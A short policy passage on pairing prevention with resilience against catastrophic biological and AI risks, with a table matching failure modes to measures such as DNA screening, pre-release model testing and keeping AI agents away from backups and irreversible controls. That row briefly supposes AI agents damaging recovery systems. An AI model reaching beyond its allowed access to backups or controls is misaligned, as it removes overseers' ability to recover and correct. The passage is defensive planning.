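Even imperfect prevention can make resilience more useful. If screening stops 70% of attempted attacks and an independent response stops 70% of the rest, only 9% succeed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' biosecurity strategy combines prevention and resilience with better ways to identify an attacker. The table matches each way resilience can fail with preventive measures that address it.

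| How resilience fails | What prevention can do | What resilience still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recover | Keep people from making mirror bacteria, and limit the most advanced AI until developers can show it is safe | Food stores and refuges if prevention fails, and protection against smaller disasters |
| The harm is faster than the response | Give defenders a model before the public | Automatic circuit breakers, and equipment that is already in place |
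| Nobody sees the harm in time | Test models before release, and report suspicious DNA orders | Monitoring for unknown viruses, and practice at working without computers |
| Too many incidents happen at once | Reduce the number of attackers through DNA screening and limits on publishing dangerous models | Spare capacity, and general measures such as clean air |
| An opponent attacks the means of recovery | Keep AI agents away from backups and irreversible controls | Offline copies and manual controls |
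| Defence costs too much | Control scarce inputs such as synthetic DNA and advanced chips | Affordable protection for essential workers and services |
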